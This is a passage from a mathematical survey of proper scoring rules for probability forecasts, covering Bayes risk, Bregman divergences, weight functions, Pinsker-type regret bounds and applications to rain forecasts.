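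An honest report can fail to minimize the expected loss even where the graph curves downwards, as it does at p = 0.5. Small departures from honesty increase the expected loss there, from 0.0625 for an honest report to 0.0672 for a report of 0.4, but a report of 0 has an expected loss of 0. Even a forecaster who is certain of a dry day should lie, since a report of 0.21 has an expected loss of about −0.013, compared with 0 for an honest report. In fact, there is no belief for which an honest report minimizes the expected loss. Checking small deviations is therefore not enough to establish that a loss is proper; the tangent at each forecast must never fall below the graph.

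The true Bayes risk of this loss also differs from the H that produced the loss. The Bayes risk is zero between about 0.07 and 0.93 and falls below zero at both ends, and it is concave, as every lower envelope must be.

### The representation theorem

So far H has been differentiable. In general we can replace the tangent by any plane that touches the graph of H at q and lies nowhere below it. Its slope h(q) is minus a subgradient of the convex function −H. The theorem of McCarthy and Savage, in the form that Gneiting and Raftery gave it and with the signs changed for losses, covers every loss that is finite except possibly on outcomes to which the forecast gives probability zero. Such a loss is proper if and only if there is a finite concave function H on the simplex and, for each q, a slope h(q) of this kind, with

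ℓ(y, q) = H(q) + ⟨h(q), e_y − q⟩.

The scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if H is strictly concave. H is the Bayes risk, and the regret is the Bregman divergence of −H, with −h(q) in place of the gradient. Savage called his 1971 version of this result "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery made it rigorous and extended it well beyond finite sets of outcomes.

Only one step of the proof is new, which is to find a slope at points where H has no derivative. The loss supplies it. Write ℓ(q) for the vector of the m penalties. Then L(p, q) = ⟨p, ℓ(q)⟩, and since L(q, q) = H(q),

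H(q) + ⟨p − q, ℓ(q)⟩ = L(p, q) ≥ H(p).

So the plane with slope ℓ(q) touches H at q and never passes below it. The list of penalties is itself a valid h(q).

The scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave. Suppose reporting q has zero regret when the true distribution is p ≠ q. Then the plane for q touches H at both p and q. Because H is concave, it lies on or above the chord between these two points. It also lies on or below the plane, which contains the chord, so H is straight between p and q and therefore not strictly concave. Conversely, if H is straight along some segment, the plane for the segment's midpoint touches H along the whole segment, so a forecaster who believes one endpoint can report the midpoint with zero regret.

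The divergence determines H up to an affine term. Two proper losses with differentiable H and the same regret for every p and q can therefore differ only by an amount that depends on the outcome alone. *Proper local scoring rules* accordingly treats such losses as equivalent.

### Three standard losses

The table lists the best-known losses that the recipe produces for any number of outcomes. The Brier loss follows Brier's original definition, which is twice the squared error for a yes-or-no event. The length of a vector q is ‖q‖ = √(q₁² + … + qₘ²), and Σ sums over the outcomes j.

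| Loss | Bayes risk H(p) | Penalty ℓ(y, q) | Regret D(p‖q) | 0.4 when 0.7 is true | 0.7 when 0.4 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 − Σ pⱼ² | 1 − 2q_y + Σ qⱼ² | Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Log | −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ | −ln q_y | Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ) | 0.184 | 0.192 |
| Spherical | 1 − ‖p‖ | 1 − q_y/‖q‖ | ‖p‖ − ⟨p, q⟩/‖q‖ | 0.124 | 0.117 |

The Bayes risk of the log loss is Shannon entropy, and its regret is relative entropy. The spherical loss, which according to Waghmare and Ziegel originated in psychology, depends on the forecast vector q only through its direction. Its regret is ‖p‖ times one minus the cosine of the angle between the true distribution p and the forecast q.

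Gneiting and Raftery's 2005 report has the forecast and the truth exchanged in the second term of the spherical divergence. The printed expression gives −0.055 for a forecast of 0.2 when the true probability is 0.4, but regret cannot be negative. Their formula for the loss itself is correct. They also give a wider family, the pseudospherical losses, which use powers and roots of order α > 1 in place of the squares and the square root. Suitably rescaled, these losses approach the log loss as α falls to 1.

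### Kinks in the Bayes risk

Under the zero-one loss, a forecaster loses one point if the outcome is not the one she thought most probable, and nothing otherwise. *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification* (Tan and Zhang, 2021) gives the Bayes risk of this loss as one minus the largest of the probabilities pⱼ. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, this is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which peaks at one half, where its graph has a kink.

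All forecasts above one half share the line that falls from 1 to 0, and all those below share the line that rises from 0 to 1. The loss is therefore proper but not strictly proper. For example, a forecast of 0.6 has no regret when the true probability is 0.9.

At one half, H has a kink, and a line of any slope s from −1 to 1 touches its graph there without crossing it. Each slope corresponds to a different way of scoring a forecast of 0.5. When rain has probability 0.7, the regret of that forecast is 0.2 + 0.2s, which ranges from 0 to 0.4. Gneiting and Raftery split the credit between tied outcomes, which makes s zero and the regret 0.2. H alone therefore does not determine the loss at a kink, and one has to state the slope as well. Gneiting and Raftery also decline to call the resulting divergence a Bregman divergence, because H is neither differentiable nor strictly concave. Bao and Takatsu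 keep the name and include the chosen subgradient in the notation. They differ only in terminology, since the regret has the same formula either way.

The tent is also the Bayes risk of the absolute error, which is not proper. A general method for making improper losses proper turns the absolute error into the zero-one loss. Dawid (2006), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, starts with an arbitrary decision problem, which consists of possible outcomes, possible actions and a loss for each pair. For a forecast q, the scorer picks an action a(q) that would be best if q were true, and gives the forecaster the loss of that action. The new loss has the same Bayes risk, and it is proper because an honest report leads to the best action under the forecaster's beliefs. Under absolute error, the best action for a belief of 0.7 is to say 1. If the scorer replaces the forecast of 0.7 with 1,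 and treats other forecasts the same way, the result is the zero-one loss.

### Forecasts of probability zero

The log loss is infinite when something happens that was forecast to have probability 0. For a yes-or-no event, this infinity comes from the slope of H, since H itself never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. As q approaches 0, the slope ln((1 − q)/q) grows without limit, the left end of the tangent line falls to zero, and the right end rises without limit. In the limit, a forecast of 0 has an expected loss of zero if the event is impossible and an infinite one if the event has any chance of happening.

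The theorem covers this case because it allows infinite penalties only for outcomes with forecast probability zero. An honest forecaster who gives an outcome probability 0 believes it will never occur, so the infinite penalty adds nothing to the expected loss, by the convention that zero times infinity is zero. For two outcomes, Reid and Williamson require that q ℓ(1, q) approach zero as q does, with a matching condition as q approaches 1. The log loss satisfies this requirement. At q = 0.001, for example, the product is 0.0069. A penalty of 1/q would not satisfy it, because the product would always be 1.

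### McCarthy's version

In general, the loss is not just the gradient of H. For half the Brier score, H(q) = (1 − Σ qⱼ²)/2 and the gradient is −q, which would give a penalty of −q_y when outcome y occurs. A forecaster who believes a binary event has probability 0.7 and reports q would then expect a penalty of −0.3 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. Bao and Takatsu use this example as a warning. The missing term is (1 + Σ qⱼ²)/2. It is the same for every outcome, so it cancels from ⟨∇H(q), p − q⟩ and doesn't affect the slope along the simplex, but it varies with the forecast and so affects which forecast is best.

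McCarthy in 1956, and Hendrickson and Buehler in 1971, avoided the problem by extending H beyond the simplex. For a vector x of positive numbers with sum s, let

H̃(x) = s H(x/s).

Doubling x doubles H̃(x), a property called homogeneity of degree one. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions then gives ⟨x, ∇H̃(x)⟩ = H̃(x). In the recipe, the terms H(q) and −⟨∇H̃(q), q⟩ cancel, and what remains is

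ℓ(y, q) = ∂H̃/∂x_y at x = q.

So a differentiable proper loss is the gradient of a concave homogeneous function. For the Brier score, this function is H̃(x) = s − Σ xⱼ²/s, where s = Σ xⱼ. Its partial derivative with respect to x_y at a point q of the simplex is 1 − 2q_y + Σ qⱼ², the loss given in the table.

Ovcharov (2015), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Bregman Divergences*, contrasts the quadratic case with the spherical one. The function −‖x‖ is already homogeneous, so its ordinary gradient −q/‖q‖ is a proper loss without any correction. He regards the homogeneous version as the one that explains properness geometrically. On the simplex, many subgradients of −H do not give a proper loss with Bayes risk H until one adds the right constant, as −q showed. On the larger domain every subgradient gives such a loss, because the touching planes all pass through the origin.

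### Continuous outcomes

Rainfall in millimetres can take any value from zero upwards. If the forecast is a density, a curve whose area over an interval is the probability of that interval, integrals take the place of sums. *Proper local scoring rules* describes a large family of examples. Choose a concave function u of one variable and let H(p) be the integral of u(p(x)) over all x. The recipe then gives the loss

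ℓ(y, q) = u′(q(y)) + ∫ [u(q(x)) − q(x)u′(q(x))] dx,

and the regret is the integral of the one-dimensional Bregman divergences between p(x) and q(x). With u(s) = −s ln s the bracket is simply q(x), which integrates to 1, and the loss is −ln q(y). With u(s) = −s² the regret is ∫(p(x) − q(x))² dx.

Differentiating H is harder to define when its argument is a whole curve. In *Functional Bregman Divergence and Bayesian Estimation of Distributions*, Frigyik, Srivastava and Gupta define the divergence with a derivative that must approximate the generator under every small change of the curve. That works for squared differences but not for entropy. If a density is zero somewhere, an arbitrarily small change can make it negative there, where the logarithm is undefined. To recover relative entropy, they allow only changes that keep the density at zero wherever it was already zero. Ovcharov instead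 uses derivatives in one direction at a time and gives conditions under which there are enough usable directions to determine a single slope. These conditions establish when H determines its loss. The representation theorem needs no derivative, since the loss always provides a plane that touches H.

Homogeneity has a practical use here. The Hyvärinen loss for an outcome on the real line is

(ln q)″(y) + ½((ln q)′(y))²,

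where the primes are derivatives with respect to the outcome. Multiplying q by a constant adds a constant to ln q, which the derivatives remove. One can therefore score a density without knowing the factor that makes its area equal to 1, which is often the hardest part to compute. With suitable behaviour at the edges, the regret is half the average squared difference between the slopes of ln p and ln q. For two bell curves with variance 1, this is half the squared distance between their means. Waghmare and Ziegel note that minimising this loss is the same as score matching, a method behind many recent advances in machine learning.

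Densities are awkward for rain, because many days have exactly none and the forecast needs a lump of probability at zero. The continuous ranked probability score avoids them. It starts from the cumulative distribution function F(x), the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x. For each threshold x, "at most x" is a yes-or-no event, and F(x) is a forecast of it. The score adds up the Brier losses over all thresholds:

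ℓ(y, F) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. Everything about it follows by integrating the yes-or-no case. If the outcomes really follow G, the Bayes risk is ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx and the regret is ∫ (G(x) − F(x))² dx. The score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

Suppose a day has equal chances of no rain and 10 mm, and the forecaster predicts 5 mm with certainty. The score for a single-value forecast is the absolute error, so the loss is 5 either way. Between 0 and 10 mm, G(x) is one half, so the Bayes risk is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. Over the same range the forecast F(x) is 0 or 1, always one half away from G(x), so the regret is also 2.5. The Bayes risk and the regret add up to the expected loss of 5.

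This score also penalises a near miss less than a large one. If 10 mm of rain falls, a forecast that puts all its probability on 9 mm loses 1, and one that puts it all on 1 mm loses 9. The log loss, applied to whole millimetres, would be infinite for both. Another advantage for meteorologists is that the score has the same units as the quantity they forecast.

### Symmetric regrets

For a yes-or-no event, a symmetric regret must be a multiple of (p − q)², a result that goes back to Savage. The Brier loss is therefore the only strictly proper loss with a symmetric regret, up to scale and terms that depend only on the outcome. With more than two outcomes, other strictly proper losses also have symmetric regrets, and Waghmare and Ziegel characterise them.

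Let k(x, x′) be a nonnegative number that measures how different two outcomes are, with k(x, x′) = k(x′, x). A kernel score compares the outcome y with independent random draws X and X′ from the forecast:

ℓ(y, q) = E k(X, y) − ½ E k(X, X′),

where E means the average over the draws. The Bayes risk is ½ E k(X, X′) with both draws from the true distribution, and the score is proper when k satisfies a condition that makes this function concave. If k is 1 for different outcomes and 0 for equal ones, the formula for a yes-or-no event gives (1 − q) − q(1 − q) = (1 − q)² when the event happens, which is the Brier loss. If k(x, x′) = |x − x′|, it gives the continuous ranked probability score. Because the formula needs only draws, forecasters can estimate it from a set of simulated weather runs.

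Every kernel score has a symmetric regret, and the square root of that regret obeys the triangle inequality, so it is a metric whenever the score is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that kernel scores are the only proper losses with symmetric regret, up to terms that depend only on the outcome, when forecasts of certainty are allowed and the slopes of H vary continuously in a suitable sense. The first condition is necessary because the quadratic loss for densities has the symmetric regret ∫(p(x) − q(x))² dx but is not a kernel score. The theorem does not apply to this loss because a forecast of certainty has no density.

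### Relative entropy and the f-divergences

Statisticians have another large family of measures of difference between distributions, which work with ratios of probabilities. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is

Σ qⱼ f(pⱼ/qⱼ).

Choosing f(t) = |t − 1| gives the total absolute difference, f(t) = (√t − 1)² gives the squared Hellinger distance, and f(t) = t ln t gives relative entropy. Among f-divergences, only relative entropy and its multiples are the regret of a proper loss. Waghmare and Ziegel credit this result to Imre Csiszár (1991).

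The reason lies in how regret depends on the truth. For two forecasts q and q′,

R(p, q) − R(p, q′) = L(p, q) − L(p, q′),

because H(p) cancels, and the right side is linear in p. Changing the forecast can therefore add only a linear function of p to the regret, so the second derivatives of the regret with respect to p cannot depend on the forecast.

Apply this to a smooth f-divergence with at least three outcomes, shifting probability in p from the second outcome to the first. The second derivative along that shift is

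f″(p₁/q₁)/q₁ + f″(p₂/q₂)/q₂.

We can change q₁ and let q₃ absorb the difference, which does not change the second term. The first term must therefore be the same for every q₁. Multiplying it by p₁ and writing t for p₁/q₁ shows that t f″(t) is a constant, say c. Integrating f″(t) = c/t twice gives f(t) = c t ln t plus a multiple of t − 1. That multiple contributes nothing because both distributions sum to 1, so the divergence is c times relative entropy.

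A weaker requirement is that a proper loss rank forecasts in the same order as some familiar distance from the truth. For a single yes-or-no event, the Brier loss ranks forecasts in the same order as |p − q|. Gneiting and Raftery report a 1985 result by Robert Nau which implies that, for distributions with densities, no proper loss ranks forecasts by total absolute difference, largest difference or Hellinger distance.

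## How curvature sets the size of the regret

The regret of a forecast q is the gap, at the true probability p, between the Bayes risk and its tangent at q. The two nearly coincide close to q, and they separate faster where the curve bends more sharply. For a yes-or-no event, one function records how sharply it bends at each probability c:

w(c) = −H″(c).

The weight function of the loss is −H″(c), which is never negative because H is concave. For the Brier loss, H(c) = c(1 − c), so the weight is 2 everywhere. For the log loss, the slope of H is ln((1 − c)/c), so the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at c = 0.5, about 101 at c = 0.01 and about 1,001 at c = 0.001.

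Any two generators of the same divergence differ only by an affine term. Taking the second derivative removes that term, so each divergence has only one weight function. This is one reason Reid and Williamson find weights easier to work with than generators.

### Adding up the curvature

The tangent formula for the expected loss is L(p, q) = H(q) + (p − q)H′(q). Differentiating with respect to the forecast, with p fixed, gives

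∂L/∂q = H′(q) − H′(q) + (p − q)H″(q) = (q − p) w(q).

The slope is the error times the weight at the forecast. Since the regret is zero at q = p, integrating the slope from p to q recovers all of it:

R(p, q) = ∫ |p − c| w(c) dc, over all c between p and q.

This formula is exact. If the forecast is 0.4 and the true probability is 0.7, the regret under the Brier loss is the integral of 2(0.7 − c) from 0.4 to 0.7, which is 0.09. Under the log loss, the integrand is 0.7/c − 0.3/(1 − c), and the integral is 0.184, as before.

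The factor |p − c| multiplies the curvature at c by its distance from the truth, so curvature close to the truth hardly counts, while curvature close to the forecast counts almost in full. This explains why relative entropy is so asymmetric near 0 and 1. When the truth is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.001, the enormous weights near 0.001 are multiplied by almost 0.5. When the truth and forecast are swapped, the same weights are multiplied by almost 0.

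Setting p to 1 or 0 in the integral gives the two penalties themselves, provided that a forecast of certainty costs nothing when it is right:

ℓ(1, q) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc from q to 1, and ℓ(0, q) = ∫ c w(c) dc from 0 to q.

One can therefore design a loss by choosing where to put its weight. In Reid and Williamson's list of examples, the weight (c(1 − c))^(−3/2) produces the penalties 2√((1 − q)/q) and 2√(q/(1 − q)). They label this loss "boosting", after a machine learning method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. They list the squared error with a weight of 1 instead of 2 because they halve the loss.

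At a kink, the slope of H drops abruptly, and w has a lump of weight equal to the drop. The Bayes risk of the zero-one loss has slope 1 below one half and −1 above it, so this loss has a lump of 2 at one half and no other weight. A forecast of 0.4 when the true probability is 0.7 has regret 2 × |0.7 − 0.5| = 0.4, and a forecast of 0.6 has none because the lump is not between 0.6 and 0.7. (A footnote in Reid and Williamson's paper gives the lump's weight as 1, which is right for half the zero-one loss; their list of examples gives 2.) Reid and Williamson credit Buja and colleagues with the general rule that a proper loss is strictly proper exactly when every interval contains some weight.

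### Which curve is bending

Statements that regret depends on "the curvature of the expected loss" are ambiguous, because L has two arguments. As a function of p it is a straight line with no curvature at all. As a function of the forecast q, its second derivative is

∂²L/∂q² = w(q) + (q − p) w′(q),

which equals w(p) at the honest forecast q = p. So the upward bend of L(p, ·) at its lowest point matches the downward bend of H at the same probability. For the log loss and p = 0.7, both are 4.76.

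The match holds only at the honest forecast. The asymmetric loss built earlier from H(q) = q − q³ has weight 6q, so the second derivative of its expected loss is 12q − 6p. If rain has probability 0.7, this is negative for every forecast below 0.35, so the expected loss curves downwards there. It still falls as the forecast rises from 0 to 0.7, as it must for a proper loss.

### The quadratic approximation

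When q is close to p, the weight hardly changes between them. Taking w(p) outside the integral leaves the area of a triangle with base and height |p − q|, and so

R(p, q) ≈ ½ w(p)(p − q)².

Halving a small error therefore cuts the regret to about a quarter. The approximation is exact for the Brier loss, whose weight is constant. For the log loss, when the true probability is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.4, it gives a regret of 0.214, which is too high by about a sixth.

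The estimate becomes much more accurate if it uses the weight at the triangle's centre of gravity, which lies two thirds of the way from the truth to the forecast, because it then also includes the next term of the Taylor expansion. Here that point is 0.5, where the weight is 4, and the estimate becomes 0.180, compared with the true regret of 0.184.

For several outcomes, let v = q − p and follow H along the straight line p + tv from t = 0 to t = 1. This is the one-variable problem again, with the truth at 0 and the forecast at 1. The weight at t is −vᵀ∇²H(p + tv)v, where ∇²H is the matrix of second derivatives and vᵀMv means the sum of vᵢMᵢⱼvⱼ over all pairs of outcomes. Therefore

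R(p, q) = −∫ t vᵀ∇²H(p + tv)v dt from 0 to 1, which is approximately −½ vᵀ∇²H(p)v.

For the log loss, the approximation is half the sum of (qⱼ − pⱼ)²/pⱼ. With true probabilities p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and forecast q = (0.45, 0.33, 0.22), the approximation gives 0.00500, and the exact regret is 0.00503.

Since the coordinates of v add up to zero, only the curvature of H in directions with this property matters. The spherical loss shows why this restriction is necessary. Its H has no curvature in the direction of p itself, but every error is still penalized, because moving in that direction changes the total probability and the difference between two forecasts never does.

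Waghmare and Ziegel's review gives this approximation with ¼ in place of ½, but ½ is correct. For the Brier loss, the second derivative is −2, so ½ gives the exact regret, (p − q)², and ¼ gives half of it. The error comes from an extra ½ on the remainder term of a Taylor expansion in the review's appendix. It also affects the worked examples, where the approximate divergence for the quadratic score of a density is half the exact one stated elsewhere in the review, although the two should be equal.

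### Equal errors in different places

Suppose one forecaster says 0.001 when the truth is 0.01, and another says 0.491 when the truth is 0.5. Both are off by 0.009.

| Loss | Weight w(c) | Regret of 0.001 when 0.01 is true | Regret of 0.491 when 0.5 is true | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 0.000081 | 0.000081 | 1 |
| Log | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 0.0141 | 0.000162 | 87 |
| Boosting | (c(1 − c))^(−3/2) | 0.297 | 0.000324 | 916 |
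| Spherical | (c² + (1 − c)²)^(−3/2) | 0.000041 | 0.000115 | 0.36 |

The ratios don't depend on the units of the loss. The spherical loss has its greatest weight at even odds and is the only one of the four that penalizes the second error more than the first.

The factor of 87 reflects how much faster data would reveal the first forecaster's error. Over 1,000 independent days, the first forecaster expects one event and will see about ten. The second expects 491 and will see about 500, a difference well within the range of luck. Multiplying the log regret by the number of days gives the expected logarithm of the ratio between the record's probability under the true chances and its probability under the forecasts. This is about 14 for the first forecaster, which corresponds to a factor of more than a million, and 0.16 for the second, a factor of about 1.18. Log loss therefore penalizes an error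 according to how quickly data would reveal it, which isn't always what the user of a forecast cares about. One can also read c as the probability at which somebody starts to act, and the right weight then depends on where those thresholds lie.

For log loss, the quadratic rule is accurate only when the error is small compared with both p and 1 − p. In the first pair, the error of 0.009 is nearly as large as p, which is 0.01, and the weight increases tenfold between the true probability of 0.01 and the forecast of 0.001. Using the weight at the truth, the rule gives 0.0041, less than a third of the actual log regret of 0.0141.

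### From a regret to an error

So far we have derived the regret from a known error. Often we want to do the reverse and ask whether a small regret guarantees that the forecasts are close to the truth.

If the weight is at least k everywhere, the exact integral is at least ½k(p − q)², and rearranging gives

|p − q| ≤ √(2R/k).

For log loss, c(1 − c) is never more than ¼, so the weight is never less than 4 and

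|p − q| ≤ √(R/2).

This is Pinsker's inequality for two outcomes. It is nearly exact around even odds. For example, a log regret of 0.184 implies an error of at most 0.303, and the actual error was 0.3. The inequality is loose near 0 and 1, because the actual weight there is far above 4. For the forecast of 0.001 when the true probability is 0.01, the bound on the error is 0.084, about nine times the actual error.

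The inequality extends to any number of outcomes. Collect the outcomes to which p gives more probability than q does, and treat them as a single event. Its probabilities under p and q differ by half the sum of the absolute differences |pⱼ − qⱼ|. Merging outcomes never increases relative entropy, so the two-outcome case gives

Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ) ≥ ½ (Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ|)².

The bound also holds for averages over days. Because the square root is concave, the average absolute error is at most the square root of half the average regret.

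A bound on |p − q| limits the expected loss in other tasks that use the forecast. Suppose somebody prepares for rain whenever the forecast is above one half, and loses one point for either kind of mistake. They make the wrong choice only if one half lies between the forecast and the truth. The wrong choice then loses 2|p − ½| more points on average than the right one, which is at most 2|p − q|. With log loss, this extra loss is at most √(2R). Bao and Takatsu collect several results of this type. In one, a user ranks two days by their forecasts, and the expected loss from ranking them in the wrong order is at most the sum of the two forecasts' errors.

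They credit Agarwal (2014) with a name for the losses that allow this argument. A loss is strongly proper, with constant κ > 0, if

R(p, q) ≥ (κ/2) Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)²

for every p and q. For a yes-or-no event the sum is 2(p − q)², so κ is half the smallest weight. That makes it 1 for the Brier loss and 2 for log loss. Bao and Takatsu quote a constant of 1 for log loss with any number of outcomes. It is valid, but Pinsker's inequality gives 2 there as well, since the squared sum of absolute differences is at least twice the sum of squares when the differences add up to zero.

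### Losses with no minimum weight

A loss can be strictly proper without being strongly proper. Take

H(p) = −(p − ½)⁴,

whose weight is 12(p − ½)². The weight is zero at one half but positive everywhere else, so every interval contains some weight and honesty is still the only best policy. The incentive is very weak near the middle, however. A forecaster who believes 0.5 and reports 0.6 has a regret of 0.0003, while one who believes 0.9 and reports 1 has a regret of 0.0131.

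For a given error e, the regret is smallest when the truth and the forecast lie on opposite sides of one half, with the truth twice as far from it as the forecast. Then the regret is e⁴/3. The best possible guarantee for this loss is therefore

|p − q| ≤ (3R)^(1/4).

Reducing the regret by a factor of 10,000 tightens the guarantee only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for log loss or the Brier loss.

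To cover such cases, Bao and Takatsu use the modulus of convexity. Let φ = −H. For two probabilities x and y, the midpoint gap is the Jensen gap halfway between them, (φ(x) + φ(y))/2 − φ((x + y)/2). The modulus ω(r) is the smallest midpoint gap between any two points at least r apart. It leads to the bound

ω(|p − q|) ≤ ½ R(p, q).

The proof uses the tangent to φ at q. At the midpoint of p and q, φ lies on or above this tangent, so replacing φ with the tangent there cannot shrink the gap. The resulting gap is exactly half the Bregman divergence D(p‖q). The same proof works with many outcomes, where r measures the distance between two probability vectors.

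In the fourth-power example, ω(r) is r⁴/16, which gives |p − q| ≤ (8R)^(1/4). The exponent is right, but the constant is larger than the smallest possible one. Bao and Takatsu prove that ω strictly increases with r exactly when φ is strictly convex. So the error must go to zero as the regret does exactly when the scoring rule is strictly proper.

Because of this generality, Bao and Takatsu's bound for log loss is weaker than Pinsker's inequality by a factor of about two in the regret, although they describe it as a slight improvement. For a regret of 0.184, their bound limits the error to at most 0.42, while Pinsker's limits it to 0.30. Their comparison relies on the inequality ω(r) ≥ r²/2, where r is the sum of the absolute differences, but expanding their formula gives r²/8.

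### No faster than the square root

Could a very large weight give a better guarantee than the square root, given that a vanishing weight gives a worse one? Under a guarantee such as |p − q| ≤ R, a small regret would imply a much smaller error than it does under the square-root guarantee.

Bao and Takatsu prove that, for a broad class of strictly proper losses, no general bound on the forecast error can shrink faster than the square root of the regret. When H is smooth, its slope falls by a finite amount between 0.1 and 0.9. That fall is the integral of w, so w cannot be infinite throughout the interval. At a probability p where w is finite and continuous, a forecast q near p has a regret R of about ½w(p)(p − q)², and hence an error of about √(2R/w(p)). Any guarantee that covers this p has to allow for errors of that size.

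Their theorem assumes that H is continuous and strictly concave, but not that it is smooth. It also assumes that either the loss is strongly proper or the ratio 8ω(r)/r² is continuous for small r and has a limit as r approaches zero. The condition on the ratio allows the fourth-power example and the pseudospherical losses with powers above 2, whose weights fall to zero at the edges.

It also admits a loss with a kink, constructed by Bao and Takatsu, whose weight is 2 everywhere plus a point mass of ⅔ at ½. If the truth is 0.51 and the forecast is 0.49, the point mass adds ⅔ × 0.01, or about 0.0067, to a regret that would otherwise be 0.0004. But it adds nothing when the truth is 0.2 and the forecast is 0.21, and a guarantee must hold in that case too.

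Strongly proper losses already achieve the square-root rate, so another loss can improve the constant in a worst-case guarantee on the probabilities, but not the rate.

### Why log loss controls many other losses

Weights can also be used to compare two losses. If one loss's weight is at most C times another's at every c, then by the exact integral its regret is at most C times the other's for every truth and every forecast.

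Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, proved that log loss controls a wide class of losses in this sense. For yes-or-no events their theorem gives

R(p, q) ≤ C × (log regret of q when p is true),

where C is any number greater than ½w(½). A forecaster who has made the log regret small has thereby limited the regret under every loss in the class, including losses that nobody has proposed yet. The loss must satisfy these conditions:

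- It is strictly proper, and forecasts of certainty cost nothing when they are right.
- As q approaches 0, the product q ℓ(1, q) approaches zero, with the matching condition at 1.
- Each penalty, ℓ(1, q) and ℓ(0, q), is a convex function of the forecast q.
- Each penalty has three continuous derivatives.

Convexity does most of the work, as a short argument with weights shows. From the integrals for the penalties, the slope of ℓ(1, q) is −(1 − q)w(q) and the slope of ℓ(0, q) is q w(q). The slope of a convex function never decreases. So (1 − q)w(q) never increases as q rises, and q w(q) never decreases. For q above one half, the first fact gives (1 − q)w(q) ≤ ½w(½). Multiplying the left side by q, which is at most 1, gives

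q(1 − q)w(q) ≤ ½ w(½).

The second fact gives the same inequality for q below one half. The weight is therefore at most ½w(½) times the weight of log loss, so C = ½w(½) is itself large enough.

For the Brier loss this constant is 1, so the theorem gives (p − q)² ≤ R, where R is the regret under log loss. Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter bound (p − q)² ≤ R/2.

Convexity in the forecast is sufficient for log loss to control another loss, but it is not necessary. Log loss has this control exactly when c(1 − c)w(c) stays bounded. The spherical loss is not convex in the forecast, but its product never exceeds 0.71, so log loss controls it as well. Log loss does not control the boosting loss, whose penalty ℓ(1, q) stops being convex above q = ¾ and whose product, 1/√(c(1 − c)), is unbounded. If the truth is 0.5 and the forecast is one in a million, the log regret is 6.2 and the boosting regret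 is 998. Painsky and Wornell include the boosting loss in their table of common examples, but their theorem does not cover it.

These results extend to more than two outcomes, with a different constant C. If a divergence sums the same one-variable divergence over all outcomes and is convex in the forecast, C must exceed the second derivative of the one-variable generator at 1. When that derivative is infinite, the result gives no bound. For the sum of squared differences, the constant is 2, and Pinsker's inequality again gives a tighter bound.

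A bound on the log regret also bounds the Brier regret, but a forecast with a tiny Brier regret can still have an infinite log regret. Painsky and Wornell illustrate this with 33,134 rain forecasts that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology issued for stations around the country in late April 2016. It rained in 9% of the cases. The forecasts had an average Brier loss of 0.0676, but their log loss was infinite because it sometimes rained when the forecast probability was zero. Painsky and Wornell then adjusted every forecast with an S-shaped curve they had fitted to January's data by minimising log loss.

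| Forecasts | Zero-one loss, threshold 0.35 | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0898 | 0.0676 | infinite |
| Corrected | 0.0901 | 0.0675 | 0.234 |

The log loss is finite, as expected, because such a curve never outputs exactly 0 or 1. The more informative result is that the correction barely increased the other two losses. The theorem gives reason to hope for this, but the result does not test the theorem, which concerns regrets rather than average losses.

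### Outcomes that become nearly deterministic

The quadratic rule suggests that the regret from lacking some information should be proportional to the variance of what is missing. *Sharp Prediction Regret under Information Restriction* (Shah, 2026) shows how this proportionality fails when the full information would make the outcome almost certain.

Suppose a river floods with probability G(τx), where x is a signal such as the water level relative to the top of the bank, and G(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve. τ sets how sharply the probability rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. When τ is very large, the river almost certainly floods if x is positive and almost never floods if x is negative. The forecaster sees only part of x. The unseen part is independent of the seen part, with mean zero and standard deviation ε.

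Under log loss, the weight in the quadratic rule is 1/(p(1 − p)). An unseen amount u changes the probability by about τG′u, and G′ = p(1 − p) for this curve, so the weight cancels one factor of G′ and the regret is about ½τ²G′ε². To average this over days, let ρ be the probability density of the seen part at zero. For large τ, only days when the seen part is near zero contribute, and the area under G′(τx) is 1/τ, so the average regret is ½ρτε².

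This can't be right for every τ, because it grows without limit as the transition sharpens. Shah proves that the smallest achievable average regret is instead close to

ρτε² / (1 + √(1 + τ²ε²/v)),

where v is π²/3 for log loss. The formula holds as ε shrinks and τ grows, however fast each does so. When τε is small, it reduces to the quadratic rule. When τε is large, it approaches ρ√v ε, which is proportional to the standard deviation of the missing part and no longer to its variance. Halving ε then halves the regret instead of quartering it.

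For ρ = 0.4 and ε = 0.01, a transition with τ = 10 gives a regret of 0.0002 under both formulas. With τ = 10,000, the quadratic rule gives 0.2 and Shah's formula gives 0.0071. They differ because the unseen part can now move the log-odds by about 100, which takes the probability from practically 0 to practically 1, and no single weight can represent the curvature over that range.

Shah wants to explain why the test losses of neural networks fall as powers of their size. In one of his models, a predictor keeps only the k largest components of a signal. If the jth largest component is proportional to 1/j, the omitted variance is proportional to 1/k. At a fixed τ the regret is also proportional to 1/k, but for deterministic outcomes it is proportional to 1/√k. Reducing the regret tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many components when outcomes are deterministic, rather than ten times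 as many, although the signal and the loss are the same.

The theorem covers losses for which −H′ takes every real value, which excludes the Brier loss. The Brier regret is exactly quadratic in p − q, but it shows the same change. Suppose the outcome is deterministic, the unseen part is normally distributed, and the forecaster reports the best probability given what is visible. The average regret is then about 0.56ρε. The forecasts are badly wrong only on days when the seen part is within a few ε of zero. Reducing ε makes those days rarer but does not shrink the errors on them.

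## Decision thresholds and why scores rank forecasters differently

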